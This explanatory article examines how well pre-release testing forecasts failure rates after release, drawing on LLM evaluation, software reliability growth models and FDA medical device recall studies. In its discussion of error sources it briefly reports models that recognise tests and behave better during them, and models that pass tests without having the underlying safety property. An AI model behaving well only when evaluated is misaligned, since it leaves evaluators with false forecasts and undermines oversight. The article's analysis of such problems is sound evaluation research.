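# How Well Pre-Release Testing Predicts AI Failure Rates After Release

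## What does it mean to predict a failure rate before release?

Developers test AI systems before releasing them and use the results to judge how the systems will behave after release. A company that builds a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may give it exam questions, pay people to provoke harmful answers from it, or run it on requests that users sent to an older model. A company that sells software for reading X-rays may compare its output with doctors' readings of a few thousand stored images. Eventually someone infers that the system will fail about as often in use as it did in testing.

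That step is a forecast, and it can be wrong even if the testers made no mistakes. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from software reliability engineering, where people had to forecast the failures of telephone exchanges and industrial control systems long before chatbots existed.

### Failures, faults and graders

A failure occurs each time a system does not do what its users require. According to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), this can happen because the system violates its specification or because the specification omits something it should contain. The second cause matters a good deal for language models, because nobody has written down everything a chatbot should do when a user asks for help with a tax return.

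It makes more sense to forecast failures than faults, because faults are hard to count. A fault is the defect behind a failure, and it can lie dormant for years until some input triggers it. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, point out that programmers in practice identify a fault by whatever change made the failure go away, and that many other changes would have worked too. Two teams debugging the same program could therefore list different faults. The idea of a single defect in a single place is even harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than lines that somebody wrote.

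A grader also has to decide whether each output was a failure. The grader can be a person, an automatic check or, increasingly, another language model. Because a grader can miss real failures and flag outputs that were fine, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) strictly distinguishes actual failures from the grader's judgements.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a stated amount of use, so the same system can have different rates depending on how use is measured. Suppose a customer-service model fails in 1% of its responses and takes ten responses to settle a billing dispute. If the failures are independent, nearly 10% of disputes will contain at least one. For software that runs continuously, the natural unit is time. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) counts failures per hour of processor time, because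 a program can fail only while it is running.

### The mix of use

Users send some kinds of input more often than others. A system's operational profile lists the kinds of input it receives in use and how often each occurs. The profile matters because a system's failure rate usually differs from one kind of input to another.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, write out the connection for systems built from language models. Divide everything users may ask into K kinds. Let p₁ be the share of use that falls in kind 1 and θ₁ the probability that the system fails on a request of that kind, and so on up to K. Then:

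failure rate in use = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

Take a system that receives only simple requests and long tasks.

| | Failure rate | Share of the tests | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| Long tasks | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| **All requests together** | | **0.59% fail** | **2.55% fail** |

The failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59% in the tests and 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55% in use. The system is the same and every individual test result was right, yet the forecast is too low by a factor of more than four. The gap is more noticeable to someone who uses the system every day. If requests fail independently, the chance of getting through N requests without a failure is (1 − failure rate)^N. For 100 requests, that is about 55% at the forecast rate and under 8% at the real one.

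Zhao concludes that reliability is a property of a model together with a particular group of users, not of the model alone. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that illustrate this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions in one reading test and 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions in another, written at high-school level. If 90% of a user's questions were like those in the first test and 10% like those in the second, the user would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be about 41%. These proportions are invented, and a real assessment would have to measure them. Zhao adds that users can also differ in what they need, so one person may count an answer as a failure when another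 who sent the same request is happy with it.

The shares usually have to be estimated from a log of past requests. Tunctürk and colleagues give each share a range. If m of M logged requests are of a certain kind, they put its share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets how cautious the assessor wants to be. With s at 2, and ten long tasks in a log of a hundred requests, the share of long tasks lies between 9.8% and 11.8%, which puts the failure rate of the system in the table between 0.58% and 0.68%. A log of ten thousand requests would shrink that range almost to nothing. The bigger worry is that the log records what people asked of the old system, and a longer log would not fix that.

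Each θ also relies on the assumption that the tests of a given kind are typical of that kind, which is a strong assumption for language models. Zhao cites a result by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. The experiment did not measure how often real users use the formats that lower accuracy.

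### Finding faults and measuring a rate

In a fault-finding test, which Frankl and colleagues call debug testing, the tester wants to find faults so that somebody can fix them, and sensibly picks hard, odd or suspicious cases. To learn how often the system will fail, the tester needs an operational test, which means sampling cases as they occur in use and waiting for failures to turn up. Zhao compares the first to driving practice, where the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly, and the second to the driving exam.

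An operational test gives a failure rate directly. Musa and Ackerman write that if testers draw cases strictly at random from the operational profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the one observed later in the field. The score on a fault-finding test depends on how the tester chose the cases, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. If 90% of the test's tasks are long, the system in the table fails 4.51% of the time. If the tester keeps only the long tasks that last year's model failed, the system may fail 40% of the time, or hardly ever if the developer has since trained it on those tasks. The number of faults found doesn't estimate the failure rate in use either, since some faults cause a failure only once in thousands of years of running.

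Reweighting can sometimes correct for a test set whose mix of cases differs from real use. A tester who recorded which cases were simple and which were long can calculate a failure rate for each kind, multiply each rate by that kind's share of real use, and add the results to get the right overall rate. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. Testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use, then scale down those results to match. Musa and Ackerman describe a rougher correction for a project whose testers had avoided repeating similar cases to find failures faster. The expected failure rate in the field was therefore half the rate in the tests.

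But reweighting works only if the test includes every kind of input that matters, because no weight can make up for cases nobody ran. The tester must also know how likely each case was to enter the test, and a prompt that an expert made up has no such probability. This is a practical problem for AI developers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), reports that the industry's test suites generally consist of prompts that people wrote, generated or selected because they were difficult, severe or adversarial.

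Developers still have good reasons to run such tests. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches by how reliable a program is after its developers have repaired every failure the tests exposed, and they constructed cases in which each approach did better than the other. Their comparison also weighed failures only by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. A developer who fears one disastrous answer in ten million has good reason to search for it rather than wait for it to appear in a random sample.

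### How much a forecast commits to

Williams and colleagues judge their own forecasts at three levels. The least demanding level is to name the kinds of failure that will occur, and a forecast is wrong if an important kind missing from the list appears after release. The second is to predict whether each known kind will become more or less common than it was with the previous model. The most demanding is to predict a calibrated rate, meaning a frequency that matches the one later observed.

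Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will invent citations in 40 of every 100,000 responses, which is less often than the old model did. After release, the new model invents them in 120 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 200 for the old model. The developer correctly predicted the type of failure and that it would become less common, but the actual rate was three times the predicted rate.

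How detailed a forecast needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A list of likely failures is enough to plan what to monitor, and knowing whether failures will become more or less common may be enough to decide whether to replace the old model. Someone deciding whether a failure is tolerable at all needs the rate. Over ten million responses, a rate of 40 per 100,000 would mean 4,000 invented citations, while 120 per 100,000 would mean 12,000. Williams and colleagues remark that a well-calibrated forecast would also give the direction of change, but this is true only if the forecast's error is smaller than the change. For example, a forecast accurate to within a factor of two cannot show whether a failure has become 1.3 times more common.

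### When the tests find nothing

When n tests turn up no failures, the result supports an upper limit on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. If the true failure rate is r, and the tests are independent and representative of use, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance is 5%. Solving for r gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to small medical trials. For n above about 30, this is very close to 3/n.

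*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. Drug-safety specialists also use it to bound the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in a drug's trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

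If a model completes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 300 failures per 100,000 uses. The true rate could be anything below that, including zero, so the limit is not a forecast of 300 failures. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to one failure per 100,000 uses would take roughly 300,000 tests without a failure, so forecasting very rare failures requires other methods.

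In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same statistics to safety tests of AI models. One of Kaur's examples is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that complied with none of them could still have a true compliance rate of up to 0.57%, and this limit applies only to requests like those in the set. AdvBench was not built to measure how often real users send such requests.

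### Where the error comes from

The simplest cause of a bad forecast is too few tests. Zhao imagines a developer who will release a service only if its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The tests give an estimate of 1.8%, but the 95% upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support release. The effective sample size can also be smaller than the number of results. Tunctürk and colleagues ran three models ten times each on web pages about nine chemicals and got 267 usable results. They acknowledge that the effective sample size is between 9 and 267, because running a model again on the same page is not the same as testing it on a new page.

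If the mix of cases in the tests differs from the mix in use, running more tests makes the estimated failure rate more precise but doesn't correct the error caused by the mismatch. Even a sample of real requests from last month can differ from what users ask after release. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, new tools, world events and the seasons as things that change what people ask. A more capable model may also attract different work.

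A forecast can also be too low if the developer used the same test to choose or tune the system. Suppose a developer tests twenty candidate versions on 500 prompts each, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. The versions will fail ten times on average, but the luckiest will typically fail only about five times. If the developer releases that version and uses its score as the forecast, the forecast will be half the true rate, even though the developer reported the score honestly. Repairing a model until it passes has a similar effect, because the repair may fix little beyond the test prompts. So does training a model on data that happens to contain the answers. Kaur therefore asks for evidence that a model has the underlying safety property and has not merely learned to pass. Some models can also recognise that a prompt comes from a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness,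 and may behave better because of it.

The last source of error is the grader. When failures are rare, even a careful grader may flag more good outputs than bad ones, so the forecast will mostly reflect the grader's mistakes. Checking the forecast after release with the same grader may not expose the problem, because the same mistakes can affect both the forecast and the measured rate.

### Why look at other fields

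Direct comparisons of forecast and real failure rates for language models are recent and few, but other fields have studied the problem for longer. Clinical AI allows something close to a controlled experiment on how the mix of use affects accuracy, because researchers can test a finished model at a hospital whose patients' data was not used to build it and measure how much accuracy it loses. Medical device regulators review evidence before a product goes on sale and keep records of later recalls. These comparisons are loose because none of these systems takes open-ended instructions from millions of people. Software is probably the closest comparison, and its engineers were concerned early on with measuring how much a product had been used. Musa and Ackerman proposed building usage meters into products so that customers could include the meter reading when they reported a failure.

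## How well have software reliability models predicted failures in the field?

Software engineers have been forecasting failures from test records since the 1970s, mostly with reliability growth models. A growth model is a curve that describes how the number of known defects (roughly the same as "faults") rises during testing. The name comes from the idea that a program grows more reliable as developers fix the defects that testers find.

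### Fitting the curve

Testers log each new defect and how much testing they had done when they found it. Defects usually take longer to find as testing continues. An engineer fits a curve to the total number of defects found, extends it until it levels off, and subtracts the defects already found from that level. The result is a forecast of how many defects customers may still run into.

One of the simplest curves is the Goel–Okumoto model:

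defects found by time t = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the total number of defects in the program, and b is the rate at which testing uncovers the ones that remain. If a is 100 and b is 0.02 per hour, testers will have found about 86 defects after 100 hours, and 14 will remain.

The engineer doesn't know a in advance and has to infer it from how quickly discoveries slow down. In this example, the testers find about 63 defects in the first 50 hours and 23 in the next 50, or 37% as many. If each 50-hour stretch continues to yield 37% as many defects as the one before, the next three will yield about 9, 3 and 1, and about 14 defects remain in total. Real logs are noisier, so in practice a computer searches for the values of a and b that best fit the whole record.

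The forecast therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. The formula holds only if every remaining defect has the same chance of discovery per hour and developers repair defects without adding new ones. Musa and Ackerman also use a logarithmic curve for programs in which some defects cause failures much more often than others. Testers find the defects that cause frequent failures early, then keep finding rarer ones at longer and longer intervals. The curve never levels off, so it gives no total from which to subtract the defects already found.

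### Tandem's four releases

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, tried the method at Tandem Computers, whose business customers expected their systems to run without interruption. Wood followed parts of four software releases through final testing and recorded the defects and hours of processor time each week. Wood then compared the forecasts with the first year of use. To keep the real figures confidential, Wood scaled all the data so that Release 1 had 100 defects in 10,000 hours of testing.

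| Release | Found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 2 and 3 together | 181 | 33 | 28 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |

In Wood's summary, the predictions of 33, 33 and 10 defects are very close to the 34, 28 and 9 found. The summary omits the separate forecast for Release 2, which was eight times too high. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, Release 3 was much the same software with some additions, and their test periods overlapped. Wood therefore treated them as one product with code added partway through testing, and adjusted the defect discovery times to what they would have been if that code had been there from the start.

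The adjustment is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem that a test log contains no information about how much use the software will get. Customers found only eight defects in Release 2 at least partly because so few of them were running it.

Wood also changed the method for Release 4, adding test hours from other groups that had been reporting many of the defects. Wood says the differences between releases were already obvious during testing, so the changes were not invented afterwards to improve the forecasts. Still, Wood concedes that no single method worked for all four releases.

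The choice of curve made an even bigger difference. Wood fitted nine growth models to the Release 1 data. At the end of testing, the Goel–Okumoto model predicted 133 defects in total, with 33 still to be found. An S-shaped version predicted 102, with 2 still to be found, and the Pareto model predicted 462, with 362 still to be found. Customers and Tandem's staff later found 34. Wood preferred Goel–Okumoto partly because its predictions had matched the field results, so its success on Release 1 is not independent evidence that it was the right choice.

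Even after a curve had been chosen, the forecasts were less certain than the table suggests. Wood predicted 33 remaining defects for Release 1 by minimising the squared distance between the curve and the data. Maximum likelihood, another standard way of fitting a curve, gave 22 from the same data. For Release 4 it gave 20, with a 90% interval from 9 to 64, which is too wide to help a manager much in deciding whether to ship.

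Wood's predictions also depended on whether he measured testing in calendar weeks or processor time. With calendar weeks, the predicted total for Release 4 fell from 457 defects in week 15 to 85 in week 19. With processor time, it rose only from 48 to 52 over the same weeks, and the actual total was 51. Calendar time included periods when testers had to stop work because of a serious defect or a scheduling conflict.

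These forecasts cover only defects that Tandem rated as major or critical, since testers seldom reported milder ones. They predict how many different defects would turn up, not how often customers' systems would fail. Wood considered forecasting the failure rate but found it too hard, mainly because hours of testing are difficult to convert into hours of customer use.

### The same method on other software

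Wood studied only one company, Tandem, and was free to adapt the method along the way. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) compared eight growth models on fifty data sets, including Tandem's four. Of the fifty, 22 came from tests of industrial software, 10 from industrial software in use and 18 from open-source projects. They fitted each model to the first two thirds of each data set and used it to predict the rest.

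A prediction counted as correct if it came within 10% of the actual total. On industrial software, the logarithmic curve did as well as any, predicting the total correctly for 12 of the 22 test records and 5 of the 10 field records. Goel–Okumoto, which Tandem preferred, was correct for 6 of the test records and 3 of the field records. On the open-source projects, the logarithmic curve was correct for only 1 of the 18 records, while Gompertz, an S-shaped curve, was correct for 8. A close fit was a poor guide to correct prediction, because the logarithmic curve fitted all 50 records well but predicted only 18 of the totals correctly.

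The 10% standard is also looser than it sounds. By the time an engineer makes a forecast, testers have found most of the defects, so a small error in the predicted total can be a large error in the number remaining. Tandem's Release 1 had 134 defects, of which testers found 100 before release, leaving 34. Any predicted total from 121 to 147 would have met the standard, so an engineer could have forecast anywhere from 21 to 47 remaining defects.

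Ullah and colleagues also set an easier task than forecasting field failures from test results. They fitted each curve to the earlier part of a failure record and used it to predict the rest of that record, so they never used test failures to predict failures in use. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) accept that growth models can forecast accurately if engineers have a reasonable amount of failure data from representative use. They add that this is little help to people who need a forecast before the software is in use.

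### Why a defect count is not a failure rate

Even if the forecast of 14 remaining defects is exactly right, how often the program will fail depends on which 14 they are. Zhao recounts a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in the study were of a kind that caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Faults that each appear once in 5,000 years of running time are found only because so many machines run the same program. If 5,000 customers run it around the clock, each such fault will cause about one failure a year among them. For any single customer, 14 of these faults would cause a failure about once in 360 years. If each of the 14 appeared once in five years instead, the same customer would have nearly three failures a year, a thousand times as many from the same number of faults.

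This also affects which repairs are worth making. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single five-year fault prevents 0.2. If tests resemble real use, testers will tend to find the frequent faults first. The faults left at release should then be rarer than average, so the count will make the program look worse than it is. But some of the remaining faults may be frequent if customers use the program in ways the testers never tried.

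### What the faults found in testing reveal about later ones

A part of a program with many faults in testing doesn't necessarily have many after release. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) compared the faults found before and after release in each module, or separate part of the program, for two versions of a telephone switching system.

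They found nearly the opposite. In one release, 93% of the faults found in testing were in modules that had none after release, and in the other the figure was 77%. Fenton and Neil suggest that the testers had tested some modules more than others. Testing may have removed most of the faults from the modules with many known faults, while those with few known faults may have hardly been tested. They could not check this, because nobody had recorded how much testing each module received.

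Later studies in the same industry had different results. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated it on five releases of an Ericsson switching product. Modules with no faults after release accounted for 13% to 36% of the pre-release faults in the three projects and 2% to 26% in the five releases. In both studies, modules with more faults in testing tended to have more faults after release.

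The Ericsson comparison is incomplete because its "post-release" faults came only from on-site tests before the product went into operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues point out that adding faults from operation could only lower their percentages, so it would not restore the original result. But even within their own data, the correlation between earlier and later faults varied widely, from 0.27 to 0.88 across the five releases. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who saw the pattern change between two successive projects by the same developers and attributed this to differences in review and testing effort.

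Fenton's explanation has therefore held up better than the original finding. The number of faults found depends on both how bad the code is and how hard people looked, so a forecaster who knows only that number cannot separate the two effects. The code's history may be a better guide to where faults remain. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) examined more than 14,000 defects in open-source programs and found that those discovered after release were concentrated in older parts that developers had changed often. This could help a team decide where to test, but it does not provide a failure rate.

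### Testing according to the operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted testers to measure the failure rate itself. In the procedure that Musa and Ackerman describe, the developers and customers agree before testing starts on what counts as a failure, on the operational profile (the mix of use described earlier) and on an acceptable failure rate. Testers then choose cases in the profile's proportions and record the processor time between failures. They keep testing and repairing until the fitted curve shows, with the confidence they want, that the program has reached the agreed rate.

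In their example, testers had seen 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. The fitted curve put the current rate at 0.85 failures per hour, and the testers could be 95% sure that it was no higher than 1.47. The target was 0.05. The best estimate for reaching it was another five hours of processor time, with about five more failures. To be 95% sure, the team would have to allow for ten hours and 14 failures. Unlike Wood's defect counts, these figures measure how often the program fails, and the main question is whether the profile is right.

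The operational profile used in testing may not match how customers use the product. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs report, describes a large industrial system whose testers worked from an operational profile. The product's reliability in its beta test still differed from what the team expected. The report attributes the gap to a difference in operational profile, and the team revised its system tests as a result. Wood writes that Tandem's customers ran so many configurations and applications that it was hard to define a profile at all. The defects customers found tended to involve conditions that testers could not easily copy, such as a very large system running continuously for months.

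A beta test doesn't require anyone to write down the expected mix of use, because the users supply it themselves. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) use beta-test data to estimate how often users will meet defects that the test missed. They divide the number of defects that came up only once by the total number of times users met any defect. If users report 200 encounters and ten defects appear just once, the estimate is that about 5% (10/200) of future encounters will involve a defect that nobody met in the test. A defect that came up only once could easily have been missed, so the number of such defects is a clue to how many others were missed.

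This approach weights each defect by how many people run into it, unlike a plain count of defects. It requires beta users who resemble later customers and a log of every encounter, not just one entry per bug. The result is a share of encounters with defects, so estimating the risk per user also requires counting the users who had no trouble.

The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is above the true figure on average, but not in every case. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the runs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated data, so its accuracy for real software remains unknown.

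### A language model is retrained, not patched

The forecasts that came close depended on four conditions that not all software meets. Testers measured their work in processor time. They had seen enough failures to fit a curve, which at Tandem took about 60% of the test period. Developers removed defects one at a time from a program that otherwise changed little. The released software was used enough for the remaining defects to cause failures.

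A language model's developer can easily measure use by counting responses or conversations, and can also get plenty of data on common failures. Tandem had data on only 42 defects for Release 4, while a large test of a chatbot can produce that many wrong answers in an afternoon.

The comparison fails because language models are repaired differently. When a programmer at Tandem fixed a defect, most of the program stayed the same, so the earlier hours of testing still counted as evidence. Retraining a language model can change the numbers it uses to answer every request. The new version may give fewer wrong answers about tax but still give some, and it may start to fail on requests that the old version handled well. So there is no single defect to count as removed, and no fixed total, a, to subtract it from.

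*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which concerns outages of machine-learning services, notes that reliability growth models usually assume a finite number of defects, but that in practice even an ordinary repair may introduce new ones. Retraining can have side effects on any part of a machine-learning model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues, cited by Zhao, found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently.

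Some changes to a chatbot are closer to a patch, such as adding a filter to block one kind of harmful answer. The model itself stays the same, so many earlier test results may still apply, but the developer would have to check because a filter can also block good answers. Zhao treats filters, standing instructions and the documents a model can look up as part of the system being assessed, so changing any of them may make some of the old evidence obsolete.

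Tandem had already seen a milder form of the problem of repairing a model until it passes its tests. Wood remarks that "the code also learns the old tests", because developers have already fixed whatever those tests can reveal.

Musa's practice of sampling tests from real use does carry over to AI. A developer who has frozen a version of a language model doesn't need a growth curve. Musa and Ackerman have a simpler model for software that nobody is repairing, such as the programs built into computer terminals. It assumes that the software and the mix of use both stay the same, so the failure rate is constant. A frozen language model stays the same, but its users may change what they ask.

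For this case they recommend an acceptance test, in which the buyer runs randomly chosen cases and decides after each failure whether to accept the software, reject it or continue testing. They set the risk of wrongly accepting the software at 10%, and the risk of wrongly rejecting it at 10% too. In their example the target is 0.1 failures per hour of processor time. After the first two failures, at 8 and 16 hours, the buyer continues testing. The third comes at 62 hours, and the evidence is good enough to accept the software well before then. If the target were one failure per 1,000 responses from a chatbot, the equivalent failures would come at responses 800, 1,600 and 6,200. The developer would have to restart the count after retraining the model.

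## Does premarket evidence predict which medical devices are recalled?

Records on medical devices cover tens of thousands of products, compared with Tandem's four releases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much evidence a manufacturer must supply before selling a device, and it keeps a public database of recalls, so researchers can check whether devices with stronger premarket evidence are recalled less often. The records are hard to interpret because the FDA demands the most evidence for the most dangerous devices.

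### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. Most class I devices are exempt from review.

Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already on the market. Laboratory tests and a technical description are often enough, without a trial on patients. The predicate may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an older device, so the chain of predicates can be long. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric et al., 2026) cites a finding that 97% of the surgical meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 trace back to six devices from before 1976.

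Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to run a clinical trial and give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. These trials can be weak. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes a review of 123 studies behind 78 heart devices approved from 2000 to 2007. About two thirds of the applications relied on a single study. The studies enrolled 308 patients on average, and only 27% were randomized. Most measured a stand-in for the patient's health, such as whether a stented artery needed another procedure, rather than a final outcome such as death.

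### What counts as a recall

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a device that violates FDA law. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a correction can be as small as a new label or a changed setting. A recalled artificial hip may stay in the patient if removing it would be riskier than leaving it in. The FDA can order a recall, but the company almost always starts it itself.

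The FDA then grades each recall by the harm the problem could do. A class I recall means a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm and a slight chance of serious harm, while class III covers problems unlikely to hurt anyone. Device classes are numbered the other way, with class III for the most dangerous devices.

### Most recalls come from the route with the lower risk

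*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. Eighty of the devices (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and another eight were exempt from review. The paper concluded that the regulatory process needed reform. The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) summarises a later study that found the same share of 510(k) devices. Of 157 cardiovascular devices with class I recalls from 2013 to 2022, 112 (71%) had 510(k) clearance.

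These studies counted how many recalled devices had come through each route, but calculating the risk of recall also requires the number that were not recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) included both. It followed every device that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017 and looked for recalls up to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
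|---|---|---|
| Devices entering the market | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

PMA devices were recalled at a higher rate than devices with 510(k) clearance. About 97% of the recalled devices had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99% of all the devices. There were 91 devices with 510(k) clearance for every PMA device, so if both groups had faced the same risk, the ratio among recalled devices would have been about the same. It was 36 to 1, and about 14 to 1 for class I recalls.

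A device that entered the market in 2008 had far more time to be recalled than one that entered in 2017. Dubin and colleagues accounted for this by comparing hazards of recall. The hazard at a given time after market entry is the rate at which devices not yet recalled have their first recall. PMA devices had 2.7 times the hazard of any recall (95% interval 2.2 to 3.4) and 7.3 times the hazard of a class I recall (4.4 to 12.1). The interval for class I recalls is wide because only 16 PMA devices had one.

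Earlier researchers had reported the reverse. One team estimated that 510(k) devices were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some of these teams counted modified versions of PMA devices as separate products. To change a PMA device, a manufacturer files a supplement to the original approval, and one device can have dozens of supplements. One earlier study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and found that 0.45% had a class I recall. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals and found 310 devices over ten years, with a risk of about 6%.

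But counting only originals may bias the comparison the other way. A significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new clearance, so the changed version enters the data as a new device. Changes to a PMA device, and any recalls they cause, are recorded under the original's number, as happened with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, a wire for an implanted defibrillator. The 32% figure is therefore closer to the risk for a whole family of versions. Schmitt (2023), in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests*, reports that supplements are associated with about a 30% higher risk of recall. If a supplement introduced the fault, the recall is also weak evidence of the original trial's predictive value, because that trial tested a different version.

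Some independent evidence supports the direction of Dubin's result. Kramer and colleagues list a 2010 analysis by the Battelle Memorial Institute in which recalls affected 0.85% of PMA devices, about five times the 0.16% rate for 510(k) devices.

### Dangerous devices get more testing

Dhawan and colleagues attribute Dubin's finding to the devices' higher risk, not to a defect in premarket approval. A pacemaker, for example, needs a clinical trial because its failure can kill someone, and for the same reason a fault in a pacemaker is more likely to lead to a serious recall. The finding therefore doesn't show that clinical trials make devices less safe.

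To measure the trials' effect, a researcher would need to know how often the same pacemakers would have been recalled if their makers had done only laboratory tests, which nobody can observe. Dubin and colleagues adjusted their comparison of all recalls for medical specialty, but a specialty such as cardiology includes both simple instruments and devices that keep people alive, so most of the difference between these kinds of device remains after the adjustment.

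Manufacturers also more often have to run follow-up studies on PMA devices. These studies can uncover problems that would otherwise be missed, so some of the extra recalls may come from better detection.

A fairer comparison would use similar devices that reached the market by different routes. Such devices exist because the FDA has cleared some class III devices through the 510(k) process. Kramer and colleagues cite a government count of 228 such clearances from 2003 to 2007, and 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices in Zuckerman's study were class III. Even among similar devices, those that took the easier route may already have been safer or more familiar.

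### Stronger and weaker trials among high-risk devices

*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers only PMA devices, so differences between regulatory routes don't affect the comparison. Of the 193 devices it followed, all approved from 2014 to 2023, 68 (35%) had a serious recall by July 2025 and 20 had a class I recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026).

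Class I recalls did vary with the design of the main trial. They affected 33.3% of devices whose trial had no comparison group, 12.4% of devices whose trial used a comparison group from another time, and 6.3% of devices whose comparison group was treated during the same trial. This is some of the best evidence that stronger premarket testing goes with fewer dangerous failures, but it rests on 20 devices. The type of device may also explain part of the difference. Class I recalls affected 23.3% of life-sustaining devices and 4.5% of the others, and a trial with a comparison group can be harder to run when patients depend on the device to live.

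Apart from trial design, most features of the devices and their trials were not significantly associated with recalls. Mooghali and colleagues conclude that premarket evaluation alone has limited power to predict safety after release. But the study included only 68 recalled devices, so it could have missed moderate associations.

One exception was that devices were more likely to have a serious recall if the FDA had required a follow-up study (40.0%, against 22.6% of the rest). The studies may have exposed faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Or the FDA may have required studies of devices it was already worried about, in which case its reviewers had some idea which devices would have problems.

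About 72% of the recalls had causes that dated from before the device went on sale, most commonly its design, so the trials often missed faults that were already there. This may be partly because the main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. A part that wears out in its third year would pass a nine-month trial even with thousands of patients.

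### What a device's predecessors reveal

Most 510(k) devices have no clinical trial to evaluate, but their applications name their predicates. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) used software to extract the predicates from applications for 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a class I or class II recall. The study then estimated how many percentage points each feature of the application added to the chance of recall.

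Applications cited 2.6 predicates on average. An increase of one standard deviation in that number, a typical amount of variation between applications, was associated with a 1.25 percentage point higher chance of recall. When the newest predicate was older by one standard deviation, the chance of recall was 0.78 points lower. The study does not establish why, but problems with an older predicate have had more time to appear, and a device based on many predicates may not closely resemble any of them.

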